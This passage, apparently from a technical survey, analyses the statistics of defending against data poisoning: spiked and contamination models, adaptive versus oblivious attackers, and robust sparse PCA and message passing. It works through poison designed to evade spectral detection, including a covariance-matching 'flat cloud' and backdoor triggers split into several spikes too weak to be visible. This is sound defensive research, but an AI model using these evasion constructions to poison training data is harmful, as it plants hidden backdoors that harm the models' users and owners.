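| 5,000 | 250 | 0.32 | 2.60 | 0.130 |
| 204,800 | 10,240 | 0.050 | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| 500,000 | 25,000 | 0.032 | 0.82 | 0.041 |

The exact crossover depends on the constant. If the threshold is 0.066 instead of 0.05, the visible shift falls below it at about 75,000 samples. The crossover is still of order d/ε² for any small ε.

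When there are too few samples, the robust bounds mostly reflect chance, and only the spiked model gives useful information about the poison. With enough samples, the robust bounds become informative, but the spiked model's predictions are more precise than any worst-case guarantee can be. That extra precision has to come from the model's assumptions about the attacker.

### Which assumption buys the extra precision?

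The spiked model assumes that every poisoned sample has the same centre and that the poison scatters around that centre exactly as clean data do. Mean-shift contamination, a model in between, keeps only the second assumption. Each poisoned sample is drawn from N(z, I), and the attacker may choose a different centre z for every sample. Work on this model therefore shows how much the second assumption matters on its own. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) remarks that the model seems only slightly different from Huber's.

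*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this model a defender's error can go to zero as the sample grows, even when the poison fraction ε is a constant such as 0.49. Each observation is a random centre plus Gaussian noise, and the centre equals the clean mean with probability at least 1−ε. With enough samples, the defender can mathematically remove the effect of the noise and find one large spike of probability at the clean mean.

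Their algorithm does this in polynomial time. It starts from a rough estimate of the mean and gives less weight to samples far from it, so that distant poisoned samples can't dominate. It then computes a weighted second-moment matrix and keeps only the directions with large eigenvalues, because most of the remaining error must lie in them. After several rounds, few enough dimensions are left for an exhaustive search.

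*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that reaching an error η takes a number of samples exponential in (ε/η)², even in one dimension. Reducing the error from ε/2 to ε/10 multiplies the exponent by 25. In the spiked model, making the smallest visible shift ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples, but the growth is not exponential. The Gaussian scatter of the poison therefore makes unlimited accuracy possible, and the shared centre greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

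Even in the mean-shift model, how much extra samples help the defender depends on the shape of the clean noise. The 2026 paper measures the difficulty with the noise's characteristic function, which describes the distribution by frequency. To recover the centres, the defender divides the data's characteristic function by the noise's, which magnifies sampling errors at frequencies where the noise's is small. For Gaussian noise it falls off very fast, so the defender needs exponentially many samples. For noise uniform on an interval it falls off slowly, and on the order of 1/η samples are enough. The paper also gives a distribution, with density proportional to (sin πx/πx)², whose characteristic function is exactly zero above a certain frequency. For that noise, the defender can't reach an arbitrarily small error with any number of samples.

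### Poison that leaves the covariance unchanged

An attacker who isn't bound by the spiked model can defeat the eigenvalue test with a small change. Let u be the unit vector along Δ, and suppose the attacker draws the poison from N(Δ, I − uuᵀ). This distribution has variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to u and no variance along u. Huber's model allows this choice, and the attacker doesn't need to see or delete any clean samples.

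The covariance of the mixture is

(1−ε)I + ε(I − uuᵀ) + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ = I + [ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² − ε]uuᵀ.

The bracket is zero when ‖Δ‖² = 1/(1−ε). With ε = 0.05, the displacement has length 1.026 and the average moves by 0.051, but the covariance remains exactly the identity because the displacement adds as much variance as the flat cloud lacks.

An ordinary Gaussian cloud with the same poison fraction and at the same distance moves the average as much as the flat cloud does, but at n = 500,000 the defender catches the Gaussian cloud and misses the flat one. The Gaussian cloud's spike strength is 0.05, so the top sample eigenvalue should be about 1.071, above the bulk edge of 1.065, and the squared overlap between the top eigenvector and the poison should be about 0.58. With this many samples, chance typically moves the top eigenvalue of clean data by less than 0.001, so the gap of 0.006 is large enough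 to detect.

The other eigenvalues don't help detect the flat poison either. Perpendicular to u, all the samples are independent standard Gaussians, whether clean or poisoned. This noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so the joint distribution of the sample eigenvalues depends on the data along u only through their sample variance, which is close to 1 with or without the poison.

A defender who somehow knew u could find the poison with simpler statistics:

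- The median along u moves by 0.066, its worst case, while the average moves by 0.051. At n = 500,000, this gap of 0.015 is about 14 times its standard error.
- The skewness along u, which is zero for clean data, becomes −0.10. Its standard error is 0.035 with 5,000 samples and 0.0035 with 500,000.
- Exactly 5% of the samples, on average, have the same value of u·x, which never happens with clean Gaussian data.

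A defender who doesn't know u has to search for it, which is difficult in high dimension. With 5,000 samples, the data have a skewness of about 2 along the direction from the centre to any single clean sample, because that sample lies so far out along it. Chance skewness this large hides the real skewness of −0.10 along u. Averaging the vectors (x − x̄)‖x − x̄‖² over the data takes less computation than searching, and gives a vector along u if the data are skewed in that direction. For the flat poison, however, this signal is distinguishable from the noise only with several million samples.

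The repeated value of u·x means that all the poisoned samples lie in one hyperplane, a flat slice of the space with one dimension fewer. With 250 poisoned samples this is not evidence of poisoning, since any 512 points in 512 dimensions share a hyperplane. With 25,000 it would be conclusive, but trying all the hyperplanes is impractical. The attacker can also spread the poisoned samples around the hyperplane with little loss of effect. If they have a variance of 0.1 along u and a slightly smaller displacement to compensate, the covariance is still unchanged and the average moves by 0.049.

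Once the data are centred, the flat cloud matches only the first two moments, so a third-moment test can find it with a polynomial number of samples. More careful attacks also match higher moments, and each further moment matched makes the contamination harder to find. One example is the hidden-direction construction behind the statistical-query bound, which *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) adapts to another kind of contamination.

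### Where the two models agree

The flat cloud might suggest that the spiked model is a poor guide to worst-case harm. For damage to the mean, it is actually a good one, unless the spike is weak. In the simple case of Huber contamination with unlimited data, the argument behind the spectral certificate gives a bound without unknown constants. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, then

shift ≤ √(ε(λ + ε)/(1−ε)).

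A flat cloud attains this bound exactly, because the poison's own variance along u, which the proof drops, is zero. With λ = 0, the bound is the 0.051 found above. The attacks behind the 0.066 limit don't contradict this, because they raise the variance along u by at least 3%. A defender who knows about this increase still can't determine the clean mean, because the same data are compatible with two different clean means.

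For a spike of strength λ, the shift is √(ελ/(1−ε)), which is the bound without its extra ε. This shift is √(λ/(λ+ε)) times the bound. When λ = 1, the spike moves the mean by 0.229 and the bound is 0.235, so no other poison with that top eigenvalue moves the mean more than about 2% further. The spike achieves 93% of the bound at the visibility threshold for 5,000 samples but only 62% at the threshold for 500,000, because the attacker gains relatively more from flattening the cloud when the spike is weak.

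So an attacker who wants to move the mean and can tolerate a large eigenvalue should put all the poison in one place, roughly as the spiked model assumes. An adaptive adversary can also delete clean samples, and the earlier attack that does this shifts the mean by 0.12, more than twice as far as the flat cloud does.

Poison below the visibility threshold can still succeed. Suppose the attacker instead wants to plant ten different triggers, each of which displaces its samples by 4.6 in its own perpendicular direction. With all 250 samples on one trigger, the spike strength would be 1, far above the threshold of 0.32. With 25 samples on each trigger, there are ten spikes of strength about 0.1, and none of them is visible in a dataset of 5,000. The total shift of the mean falls from 0.23 to 0.07, so this is a worse attack on the mean. It is a much better backdoor attack if 25 samples are enough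 to teach a network each trigger. Neither calculation shows whether they are enough, because both describe only the features, not what the network learns from them.

The table sets out the two positions for the running example. The contamination column uses Huber's model.

| | Spiked model | Contamination model |
|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | Clean data are Gaussian with identity covariance; so is the poison, around one other centre | Clean data are Gaussian with identity covariance; the poison fraction is 5% |
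| What it predicts or bounds | The limits of the top eigenvalue and eigenvector for a given displacement | The error in the mean, whatever the poison |
| With 5,000 samples | Poison is visible if it shifts the mean by more than 0.13 | The best guaranteed error is of order 0.32, mostly from chance |
| With 500,000 samples | Poison is visible if it shifts the mean by more than 0.041 | No method can guarantee an error below 0.066 |
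| If the eigenvalues look clean | The shift is below the visible size | The shift can still be 0.051, even with unlimited data |
| What it leaves open | Poison of any other shape, and the effect on a trained network | Which samples are poisoned, how much harm a particular attack did, and the effect on a trained network |

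## Does it matter whether the attacker has seen the clean data?

An attacker may know the defender's algorithm, the distribution of the clean data, or the defender's actual clean samples. All the attackers described so far may know the algorithm and the distribution, but only the adaptive adversary sees the samples. Anyone can estimate the distribution of a class of bird photographs by collecting similar ones, but seeing the defender's samples requires access to the dataset.

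One can easily construct an algorithm for which this access matters. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) considers fair coin flips and an algorithm that accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Suppose there are 5,000 flips and the adversary controls 250. The number of heads among the other 4,750 has a standard deviation of about 34, so the algorithm accepts about 1% of the time whatever an oblivious adversary does. An adaptive adversary can count the heads first and never needs to change more than 50 flips to reach a multiple of 100, so it can make the algorithm accept every time.

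Few useful algorithms are this sensitive to whether the attacker has seen the clean data. Blanc and colleagues proved that seeing the samples gives an attacker almost no advantage against a statistical-query algorithm, which uses only averages of the data. With enough samples, the clean data's contribution to each average is close to its expected value on nearly every draw, and an attacker who knows the distribution can calculate that value without seeing the samples.

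### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

Other algorithms that withstand an oblivious adversary can get similar protection if the defender collects more data than the algorithms need.

1. The defender collects a larger dataset of m samples.
2. The adaptive adversary inspects all m and corrupts up to εm of them.
3. The defender picks n of the m at random and runs the original algorithm on those.

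In the coin example, the adversary can still fix the number of heads in the large dataset, but not in a random 5,000 of those flips. That number again varies by about 35, so the algorithm goes back to accepting about 1% of the time.

Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling neutralises adaptivity for every algorithm when the attacker can only add points, and conjectured that it does so for other kinds of corruption. They also showed that if any modification of an algorithm neutralises adaptivity using m samples, subsampling does so using on the order of m² samples. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) then proved the conjecture for all types of corruption, including deleting samples, replacing them and changing their labels.

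The theorem compares adaptive and oblivious attackers who may make the same kinds of change. If the adaptive attacker can replace samples, its oblivious counterpart chooses a new distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one, which means it moves at most a share ε of the probability. The defender then draws independent samples from the new distribution. This oblivious attacker can selectively suppress clean data by a rule fixed in advance, so it is stronger than a Huber attacker, who can only add poison.

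The proof shows that, after subsampling, any adaptive attack looks almost like an oblivious attack chosen at random. Suppose the attacker may change half of a dataset of fair coin flips. An adaptive attacker can turn over every coin showing the rarer face, leaving all heads or all tails with equal probability. Two flips drawn from the result are both heads half the time and both tails half the time. No single oblivious attack has this effect, but an oblivious attacker who tosses a private coin to choose between all heads and all tails reproduces it exactly. An algorithm that withstands each oblivious attack separately also withstands a random choice among them.

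To find the right random choice in general, Blanc and Valiant condition on the values of k samples picked at random from the corrupted dataset. Let K be the number of values that a given sample may have after the attack, and let τ be the largest change in the probability of any outcome that the defender will accept. A result called the pinning lemma implies that, with k of order n² ln K/τ², a random n of the remaining samples are nearly independent, as they would be under an oblivious attack. Conditioning can also push the distribution slightly outside the oblivious attacker's budget. This adds an error of roughly n√(k ln K/m), which falls below τ once m is of order

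n⁴(ln K)²/τ⁴.

In the running example, n = 5,000. If the attacker can only delete samples, K = 2, because each sample either stays or goes, and the defender would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ samples, ignoring constants and τ. If the attacker can replace a sample with any 512 numbers of 32 bits each, ln K is about 11,400 and the requirement rises to 8 × 10²². Setting τ = 0.1 multiplies both requirements by 10,000. The theorem shows that if a task is feasible against an oblivious adversary, the data and computing time it requires against an adaptive one are larger by at most a polynomial factor, but no defender could collect as many samples as the proof uses.

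A better proof might reduce the number of extra samples needed, but it can't eliminate them. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many values a distribution can produce when all of them are equally likely and there are at most a million. Without poisoning, about 1,000 samples are enough, because the defender can estimate the number from how often values repeat. An oblivious attacker who suppresses half of the distribution changes that frequency by only a constant factor. An adaptive attacker can delete the repeats, and the defender then needs on the order of a million samples. In general, m must be at least about n².

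### What the equivalence does not upgrade

The theorem requires an algorithm that already withstands every oblivious corruption of the relevant type. For example, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) first proves a guarantee for learning linear classifiers under arbitrary oblivious contamination, where the samples remain independent and the proof is simpler. It then cites the equivalence to extend the guarantee to an adaptive adversary.

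A result in the spiked model can't be extended in this way because it covers only one family of poison. The flat cloud is also an oblivious attack, and the top-eigenvalue test misses it, so the test does not satisfy the theorem's premise even when the adversary is not adaptive.

Subsampling would weaken that test. Keeping a random 5,000 of 500,000 samples raises the smallest visible displacement from 0.82 to 2.60. Blanc and Valiant recommend trying subsampling when it is unclear which kind of attacker to expect, but a defender with a fixed dataset has to weigh that advice against the loss of statistical power.

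### Testing whether the mean has moved

Polynomial factors matter a great deal when data are limited. Canonne and colleagues worked out almost exactly how much an attacker gains from seeing the samples in one basic problem, Gaussian mean testing. The defender has to decide whether the clean data come from N(0, I) or from N(μ, I) for some unknown μ of length at least α. Without poison, the defender can do this by checking the length of the samples' average, which takes about √d/α² samples. Estimating μ to within α takes about d/α², which is far more when d is large.

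Against an oblivious adversary, the number of samples needed is

max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)),

and against an adaptive adversary it is

max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴).

Both formulas omit logarithmic factors. They require α to be at most a constant and ε to be smaller than α by a logarithmic factor. The adaptive formula comes from earlier work by Shyam Narayanan, one of the paper's authors.

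If d = 10⁶, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, then up to constants and logarithmic factors, the test needs 100,000 samples without poison, about 220,000 against an oblivious adversary and 1,000,000 against an adaptive one. Estimating the mean to the same accuracy would take 100 million samples.

The gap exists only when ε is greater than about α/d^(1/4). In the running example, where d = 512 and ε = 0.05, it covers only shifts between 0.13 and 0.24. Above 0.24, both formulas reduce to √d/α², and below 0.13, Huber contamination can hide the shift however many samples the defender has.

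### Why testing differs from estimation

Suppose the defender in the million-dimensional example has 500,000 samples, which is between the two requirements. For clean data centred at zero, the squared length of the average is about d/n = 2, give or take 0.003. A true shift of 0.1 adds α² = 0.01, so the test works well without poison.

An adaptive adversary can see which way the clean average happens to point. It gives each of its 5,000 samples a component of one standard deviation in that direction, which is unremarkable for a single sample. Together, these components increase the squared length of the overall average by about 2ε√(d/n) = 0.028, nearly three times the signal. The adversary can also hide a real shift by using components in the opposite direction.

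An oblivious adversary must choose its points before the clean average exists. In d = 1,000,000 dimensions, the cosine between a direction fixed in advance and the clean average is typically about 1/√d = 0.001. If the poison otherwise resembles clean data, its overlap with the clean average changes the squared length by only about 0.0004.

An oblivious attacker can still do damage by placing its samples far out in a shared direction, but those samples form a group the defender can look for. An ordinary filter uses the whole dataset to choose which samples to remove, so the surviving clean samples would depend on the poison and the defender would lose the benefit of facing an oblivious attacker. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data at random. They use one part to find suspicious directions, then remove points from the other part that lie extremely far out along them. The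 cut-off is high enough that the filter is unlikely to remove any clean sample.

Canonne and colleagues show that the adaptive requirement stays the same if the adversary can see the samples but only add points, so the ability to delete clean data does not explain the gap. In efficient estimation of a Gaussian mean, by contrast, deleting clean data seems to matter more than seeing it.

Estimation shows no such gap because its error depends little on whether the poison aligns with the chance error. If the poison moves the average by ε and chance moves it by √(d/n), the total error is ε + √(d/n) when the two point the same way and √(ε² + d/n) when they are perpendicular. These differ by a factor of at most √2. A test, however, works with so few samples that the chance error, 1.41 in the example, is 14 times the shift to be detected. It succeeds only because the defender can predict the length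 of the chance error very precisely, and an adaptive adversary makes that prediction unreliable.

*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares an estimator's output before and after the same dataset is corrupted. For a Gaussian mean, corruption can move every estimator with the optimal error rate on clean data by at least order ε + √(εd/n). The √(εd/n) term appears even if the attacker only replaces randomly chosen samples with fresh clean ones. A slow estimator matches the bound against an adaptive adversary, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, √(εd/n) is 0.07 and ε is 0.05, so a large part of the movement requires no knowledge of the data or malicious intent.

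### The gap for efficient algorithms

The test that does better against an oblivious adversary uses an exponential-time search to find suspicious directions. Canonne and colleagues also give a quadratic-time test that withstands an adaptive adversary with about max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴) samples, provided that α is at least a constant times ε√log(1/ε). They show that low-degree polynomial tests need this many samples even under Huber contamination. An earlier reduction by Brennan and Bresler from the planted clique problem, which is the problem of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network, gives similar evidence. Together, these results suggest that a defender with limited computing time gains almost nothing here from an attacker's ignorance of the data, though neither result is a proof covering all fast algorithms.

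The spiked model gives the same sample size. Suppose the true mean has length 0.1 and the attacker centres a Gaussian cloud of poison 10 standard deviations from it, on the opposite side of the origin, so that the overall average is exactly zero. A test based on the length of the average then detects nothing. The spike strength is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99, which exceeds the BBP threshold √(d/n) when n is above about 1.02 million. In general, the spike strength is about α²/ε, which exceeds the threshold when n > dε²/α⁴. A fast spectral method therefore starts to detect this oblivious attack at the same sample size as the adaptive requirement.

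### Later comparisons

Some testing problems have no comparable gap. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows this for tests that choose between two fully specified distributions. For any fixed δ > 0, the number of samples needed against an adaptive adversary with poison fraction ε is at most a constant times the number needed against an oblivious adversary with fraction (1+δ)ε. The best test against an oblivious adversary gives each sample a bounded score and adds up the scores, so the most damaging point to add does not depend on the clean samples. In mean testing, by contrast, the shift may point in any direction, and the squared length of the average depends on how pairs of samples line up, which an attacker who sees the clean samples can exploit.

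The small allowance in ε is necessary because some testing problems are sensitive to the poison fraction. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which a vanishingly small relative increase in ε raises the number of samples needed by a polynomial factor.

With infinitely many possible data values, the gap can be infinite. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) shows that if an unknown distribution from a known class can be estimated from clean data, it can still be estimated when an oblivious adversary adds points. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) give a class that can be learned from clean data but not against an adaptive adversary, however many samples the learner has. The adversary makes samples from different distributions look alike by adding the points that a deleting adversary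 would have removed. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, whose bound grows with ln K and is infinite when K is infinite. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived, and data stored on a computer have finite precision, so the result matters more for theory than for practical defences.

A different separation concerns which clean examples the attacker can remove. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two attackers on training data for classifiers. A malicious adversary may overwrite a random subset of the examples, while a nasty adversary sees the whole dataset and chooses which ones to overwrite. If a learning algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, efficient learning is possible against both adversaries or neither, though the error against the nasty one may be larger by about the noise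 rate. If the distribution is fixed, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, there is a learning problem that a fast algorithm solves with malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

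This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem either, because the malicious adversary can't choose which clean examples disappear. For algorithms whose output doesn't change when two copies of an input are added with opposite labels, the tolerable noise rates differ by at most about a factor of two.

### Keeping the training data secret

Canonne and colleagues suggest that if oblivious adversaries are weaker than adaptive ones, a defender could partly protect against poisoning by keeping the training data secret. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data do not give much more robustness than public data. These views are compatible because the equivalence theorem ignores polynomial factors in the sample size, which matter to a defender with a fixed dataset. But the factor is less than five in the million-dimensional example, and only a defender who can run an exponential-time test benefits.

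Hiding the clean data can matter more when the algorithm is fragile. Blanc, Lange and colleagues cite work by Deng and co-authors on a method that selects relevant features using Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. An adversary who sees the data before adding points often makes the method choose the wrong features, but one who adds points without seeing the data does not. A defender who relies on such a method has good reason to hide the data. An algorithm with a guarantee against adaptive adversaries is safer, where one exists, because the guarantee still holds if the data leaks.

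Many attacks, including the flat cloud, require the attacker to know only the clean distribution. The earlier attack that combines deletions with poison can also work without the attacker seeing the clean data, for instance if the attacker tampers with the collection software so that it drops images whose features are far from the centre in a chosen direction. For the grey-pixel backdoor, an attacker could use any photographs of planes.

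## Do spectral methods for finding a hidden direction survive adversarial changes to the data?

The formulas for the top eigenvalue and eigenvector describe unaltered data. To test how far a defender can rely on them, one can take data with a spike, let an adversary change the data slightly, and see which algorithms still find the direction. In most work on this question, the spike is a real pattern, such as a few measurements that vary together, and the adversary wants to hide it.

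### Small changes to every entry

d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse PCA*, arrange n samples with d features as the rows of a matrix

Y = W + √β·u₀v₀ᵀ + E.

Here W is standard Gaussian noise and the unit vector v₀ is the hidden direction. The vector u₀ holds n independent Gaussian numbers, which set how strongly the pattern appears in each sample, and β is the spike strength. Only k of the d entries of v₀ are nonzero, hence the name sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The adversary may choose any E, knowing everything else, as long as no entry exceeds a constant times

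√(β/k) · min(√β, 1).

An adversary could destroy the signal with changes of roughly this size. If the nonzero entries of v₀ have equal magnitude, the spike contributes about √(β/k) to each entry it affects, so an adversary who can change entries by that much could subtract the spike. When β is below 1, changes of about β/√k are enough to give an unrelated sparse direction as much variance as v₀.

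The adversary here can change every sample but can move each entry only slightly. A guarantee against such changes doesn't imply a guarantee against an adversary who replaces a fraction of the samples, or vice versa.

### How the standard methods fail

Suppose the running example, with 5,000 samples and 512 features, contains a spike of strength β = 1 spread evenly over k = 10 features. This is well above the BBP threshold of 0.32, so without an adversary the top eigenvector would point roughly along the spike's direction, v₀. But an adversary can create a stronger spike by adding or subtracting 0.05 in every entry, with the signs arranged so that all the changes lie along one direction. The new spike has strength 512 × 0.05² = 1.28, so the top eigenvector points roughly along it instead. The second eigenvector would still point roughly along v₀, but the adversary can add more spikes.

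d'Orsi and colleagues describe a subtler attack that leaves no trace in the eigenvalues. Add up the samples, weighting each by its entry in u₀ and scaling the weights to have unit length. The squared length of the sum is about d from noise plus βn from the spike. The adversary shrinks the noise in this one weighted sum until the total is back to d. With 5,000 samples, 50,000 features and β = 5, the noise contributes 50,000 and the spike 25,000, so the adversary halves the noise part. It needs to change a typical entry by only about 0.004. The BBP threshold is 3.2 here, so the spike was visible before the attack, but afterwards the eigenvalues look like those of pure noise.

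In general, this attack changes each entry by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. It works only if βn is at most about d, and a spike above the BBP threshold can meet that condition only when there are more features than samples. The attack therefore can't hide a visible spike in the running example.

Two other common methods use the sparsity of v₀, and both are also easy to fool:

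- Diagonal thresholding keeps the k features with the largest variance and computes the top eigenvector of those alone. In the running example, the ten relevant features have variance 1.1 and the others 1, with a chance error of about 0.02. If the adversary multiplies the 502 irrelevant features by 1.05, their variances rise to about 1.1 too. Since there are so many of them, chance puts irrelevant features in nearly all of the top ten places.
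- Covariance thresholding sets the small entries of the sample covariance to zero and takes the top eigenvector of what remains. The adversary adds a faint common pattern to the irrelevant features. It hardly affects which entries survive, but its contributions to the survivors all pull the same way and add up to a large eigenvalue. d'Orsi and colleagues plant more than log d such patterns, so that searching the space they span for v₀ takes more than polynomial time.

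These attacks need only small changes to each sample because the changes accumulate over thousands of samples. In the related spiked Wigner model, the defender observes a symmetric matrix of signal plus noise, and the adversary alters that matrix instead of the underlying samples. Diagonal thresholding is robust in this model because small changes to the diagonal entries do not accumulate.

### Why the semidefinite programme survives

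A method called the basic semidefinite programme, or basic SDP, withstands all changes within the limit. Instead of searching over directions, it searches over d × d matrices X:

maximise ⟨YᵀY, X⟩ subject to X ⪰ 0, trace X = 1 and Σ|Xᵢⱼ| ≤ k.

The brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and X ⪰ 0 means that X is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. For every unit vector v with at most k nonzero entries, the matrix vvᵀ meets these conditions, and its score is n times the average squared value of the data along v. The programme therefore covers all sparse directions. It also allows other matrices, which makes it solvable in polynomial time.

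The reason for its robustness is easiest to see in the Wigner model, where the defender observes M = βv₀v₀ᵀ + W + E. Let v be the sparse unit vector with the highest value of vᵀMv. It scores at least as well as v₀, so

β(v·v₀)² + vᵀWv + vᵀEv ≥ β + v₀ᵀWv₀ + v₀ᵀEv₀.

Let B_W and B_E be the largest absolute values that the noise and the adversary's matrix can reach along any sparse direction. Rearranging gives

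(v·v₀)² ≥ 1 − (2/β)(B_W + B_E).

If no entry of E exceeds e, then B_E is at most ke. Changing each entry by up to 1% of β/k therefore lowers the guaranteed squared overlap by at most 0.02, regardless of the pattern of changes.

Exhaustive search over sparse directions is robust for this reason, but it takes exponential time. The basic SDP is robust because its constraints imply similar bounds. For any symmetric matrix M and feasible solution X, ⟨M, X⟩ is at most k times the largest absolute entry of M, and also at most the largest eigenvalue of M. The programme thus certifies an upper bound on the value that noise can produce, and an adversary can't defeat it with changes too small to move that bound. The spectral certificate for means similarly bounds the damage using a quantity the defender can compute. The thresholding methods have no such certificate.

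d'Orsi and colleagues prove that the basic SDP reaches a squared overlap of 0.99 with probability 0.99 when β is at least a constant times

min{(k/√n)·√log(2 + d/k² + d/n), d/n + √(d/n)}.

When d is at most n, the second expression is of order √(d/n), like the BBP threshold, and the first is roughly the signal strength that covariance thresholding needs on unaltered data. For a dataset shaped like the running example, robustness therefore raises the required signal strength by at most a constant factor. That factor still matters, because the spiked formulas give the exact point where detection begins and this theorem doesn't.

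Later work weakens the Gaussian assumption. *A Randomized Algorithm for Sparse PCA based on the Basic SDP Relaxation* (2025) argues that real data rarely consist of a sparse signal plus independent Gaussian noise, and shows that the basic SDP tolerates bounded adversarial changes under a more general covariance model. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations* (He, Wang and Yang, 2024) instead uses mixed-integer programming to recover the hidden vector in the spiked model over a wider range of parameters than earlier results.

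### The price of robustness

The cost is larger when there are many more features than samples. On unaltered data, the top eigenvector, cut down to its k largest entries, works once β is about √(d/n) + (k log d)/n. d'Orsi and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm matches this when an adversary can make changes of about 1/√n per entry. For a constant t and d up to about n^(0.99t−1), they construct altered data with a spike as strong as order

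(k/n)·(d/k)^(1/t)

that low-degree polynomial tests can't distinguish from pure Gaussian noise. For example, with d = n^1.9 features, k = n^1.4 of them in the spike, and t = 3, the ordinary spectral method starts to work at about β = n^0.45, while the low-degree tests fail on altered data up to about n^0.57. Exhaustive search would still succeed, so the price is in computing time.

The construction matches moments, like the hidden-direction attack behind the statistical-query bound. It starts with n − 1 rows of Gaussian noise and adds one row that has about k large entries and whose distribution agrees with a Gaussian in its first 2t − 2 moments. A random rotation then mixes this row into all the others. A test for this row has to estimate a higher moment, which takes about n^t features. Like other low-degree bounds, this is strong evidence but not a proof. When d is larger than about n^t,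 a sum-of-squares algorithm reaches the signal strength above in time d^O(t).

Novikov (2023), in *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding*, improved the guarantees for k close to √d, which is about 23 features in the running example. When n is at least of order d, the earlier polynomial-time methods all need a signal stronger than some fixed multiple of √(d/n). Novikov's algorithm works at any chosen fraction of that strength in polynomial time, although the exponent in its running time grows as the fraction shrinks. Li reviews evidence that fast algorithms can't beat the BBP threshold, but that evidence concerns spikes in which a fixed share of the entries is nonzero, so Novikov's result doesn't contradict it.

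The algorithm also tolerates adversarial changes, using only the basic SDP with some processing before and after. But the changes must be smaller than the 2020 theorem allows, and the limit gets lower as the signal gets weaker.

### Hidden communities and corrupted rows

Researchers found the same pattern earlier in community detection, where the task is to recover hidden groups from a network. In the standard model, n vertices are split into two equal groups, and the average number of connections per vertex is a. Two vertices are connected with probability (1 + b)a/n if they are in the same group and (1 − b)a/n if they aren't. When a is small compared with n, an algorithm can do better than guessing if and only if b²a > 1. The boundary, b²a = 1, is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold and is the network counterpart of the BBP threshold.

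*Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that an adversary could break the first algorithms to reach the threshold by altering a number of edges that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. A semidefinite programme tolerates many more edge changes, up to a small constant times n√a, because the communities raise its value by order n√a while changing one edge moves it by at most 2.

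Replacing samples resembles node corruption, a stronger attack in which the adversary picks a share μ of the vertices and rewrites all their connections. This can change about μna edges, which exceeds n√a when a is large. Ding and colleagues still reach the threshold. Their method searches for a large subset of vertices and a matrix X that together score highly, while requiring the largest eigenvalue of the subset's centred connection matrix to be small in absolute value. This condition prevents any small group of vertices from accounting for much of the score, so the score would stay high if the corrupted vertices were deleted. On the clean vertices, only the real communities can produce such a score. A sum-of-squares version of the search runs in polynomial time.

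The same argument works for a spiked matrix A = σxxᵀ + W, where x is a hidden vector of ±1 entries and an adversary rewrites a share μ of the rows and the matching columns. Ding and colleagues recover x better than chance whenever σ exceeds 1, the BBP threshold of this model, by a constant margin. No algorithm, however slow, was previously known to achieve this with a constant share of corrupted rows. The tolerable μ must shrink as σ approaches 1, so recovery near the threshold is possible only when the corruption is small.

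*Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024) extends recovery above the threshold to any fixed number of communities when an adversary changes a small multiple of n edges. *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (2025) aims for the best possible error rate when an adversary corrupts nodes. The previous result for that rate with q communities needed a signal b²a of order q¹⁰², far above the threshold of order q².

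Some adversaries change the threshold. A monotone adversary may only add edges within communities and remove edges between them. Ding and colleagues cite a proof that these changes, though they seem helpful, make recovery impossible near the threshold, even with unlimited computing time.

### Robust message passing

Approximate message passing, or AMP, is a family of algorithms that repeatedly multiply a vector by the data matrix and then apply a simple function to each coordinate. These algorithms often extract a spike as well as any known efficient method, but one large rank-one change to the matrix can make them fail. Ivkov and Schramm (2024), in *Fast, robust approximate message passing*, give a method that approximates AMP's output on a symmetric n × n matrix when given a copy in which an adversary has rewritten an εn × εn block. In a test on a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix with a corrupted 60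 × 60 block, their method did much better than ordinary AMP. Deleting oversized eigenvalues worked about as well in that test, but it has no guarantee.

That result covered matrices of pure noise. Ivkov and Schramm (2026), in *Easy, robust approximate message passing for planted spike models*, extend it to matrices with a spike. AMP often starts from the top eigenvector, so they first recover a good approximation to the eigenvector of the unaltered matrix:

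1. Compute the top eigenvector of the matrix.
2. If its εn largest coordinates hold too much of its squared length, choose one of them with probability proportional to its square, and delete that row and column.
3. Repeat until the eigenvector is spread out.

This is a filter, applied to coordinates instead of samples, and each deletion hits a corrupted row with probability at least one-half. For a spike of strength λ, with the BBP threshold at λ = 1, the squared overlap with the original eigenvector is at least 1 minus a constant times

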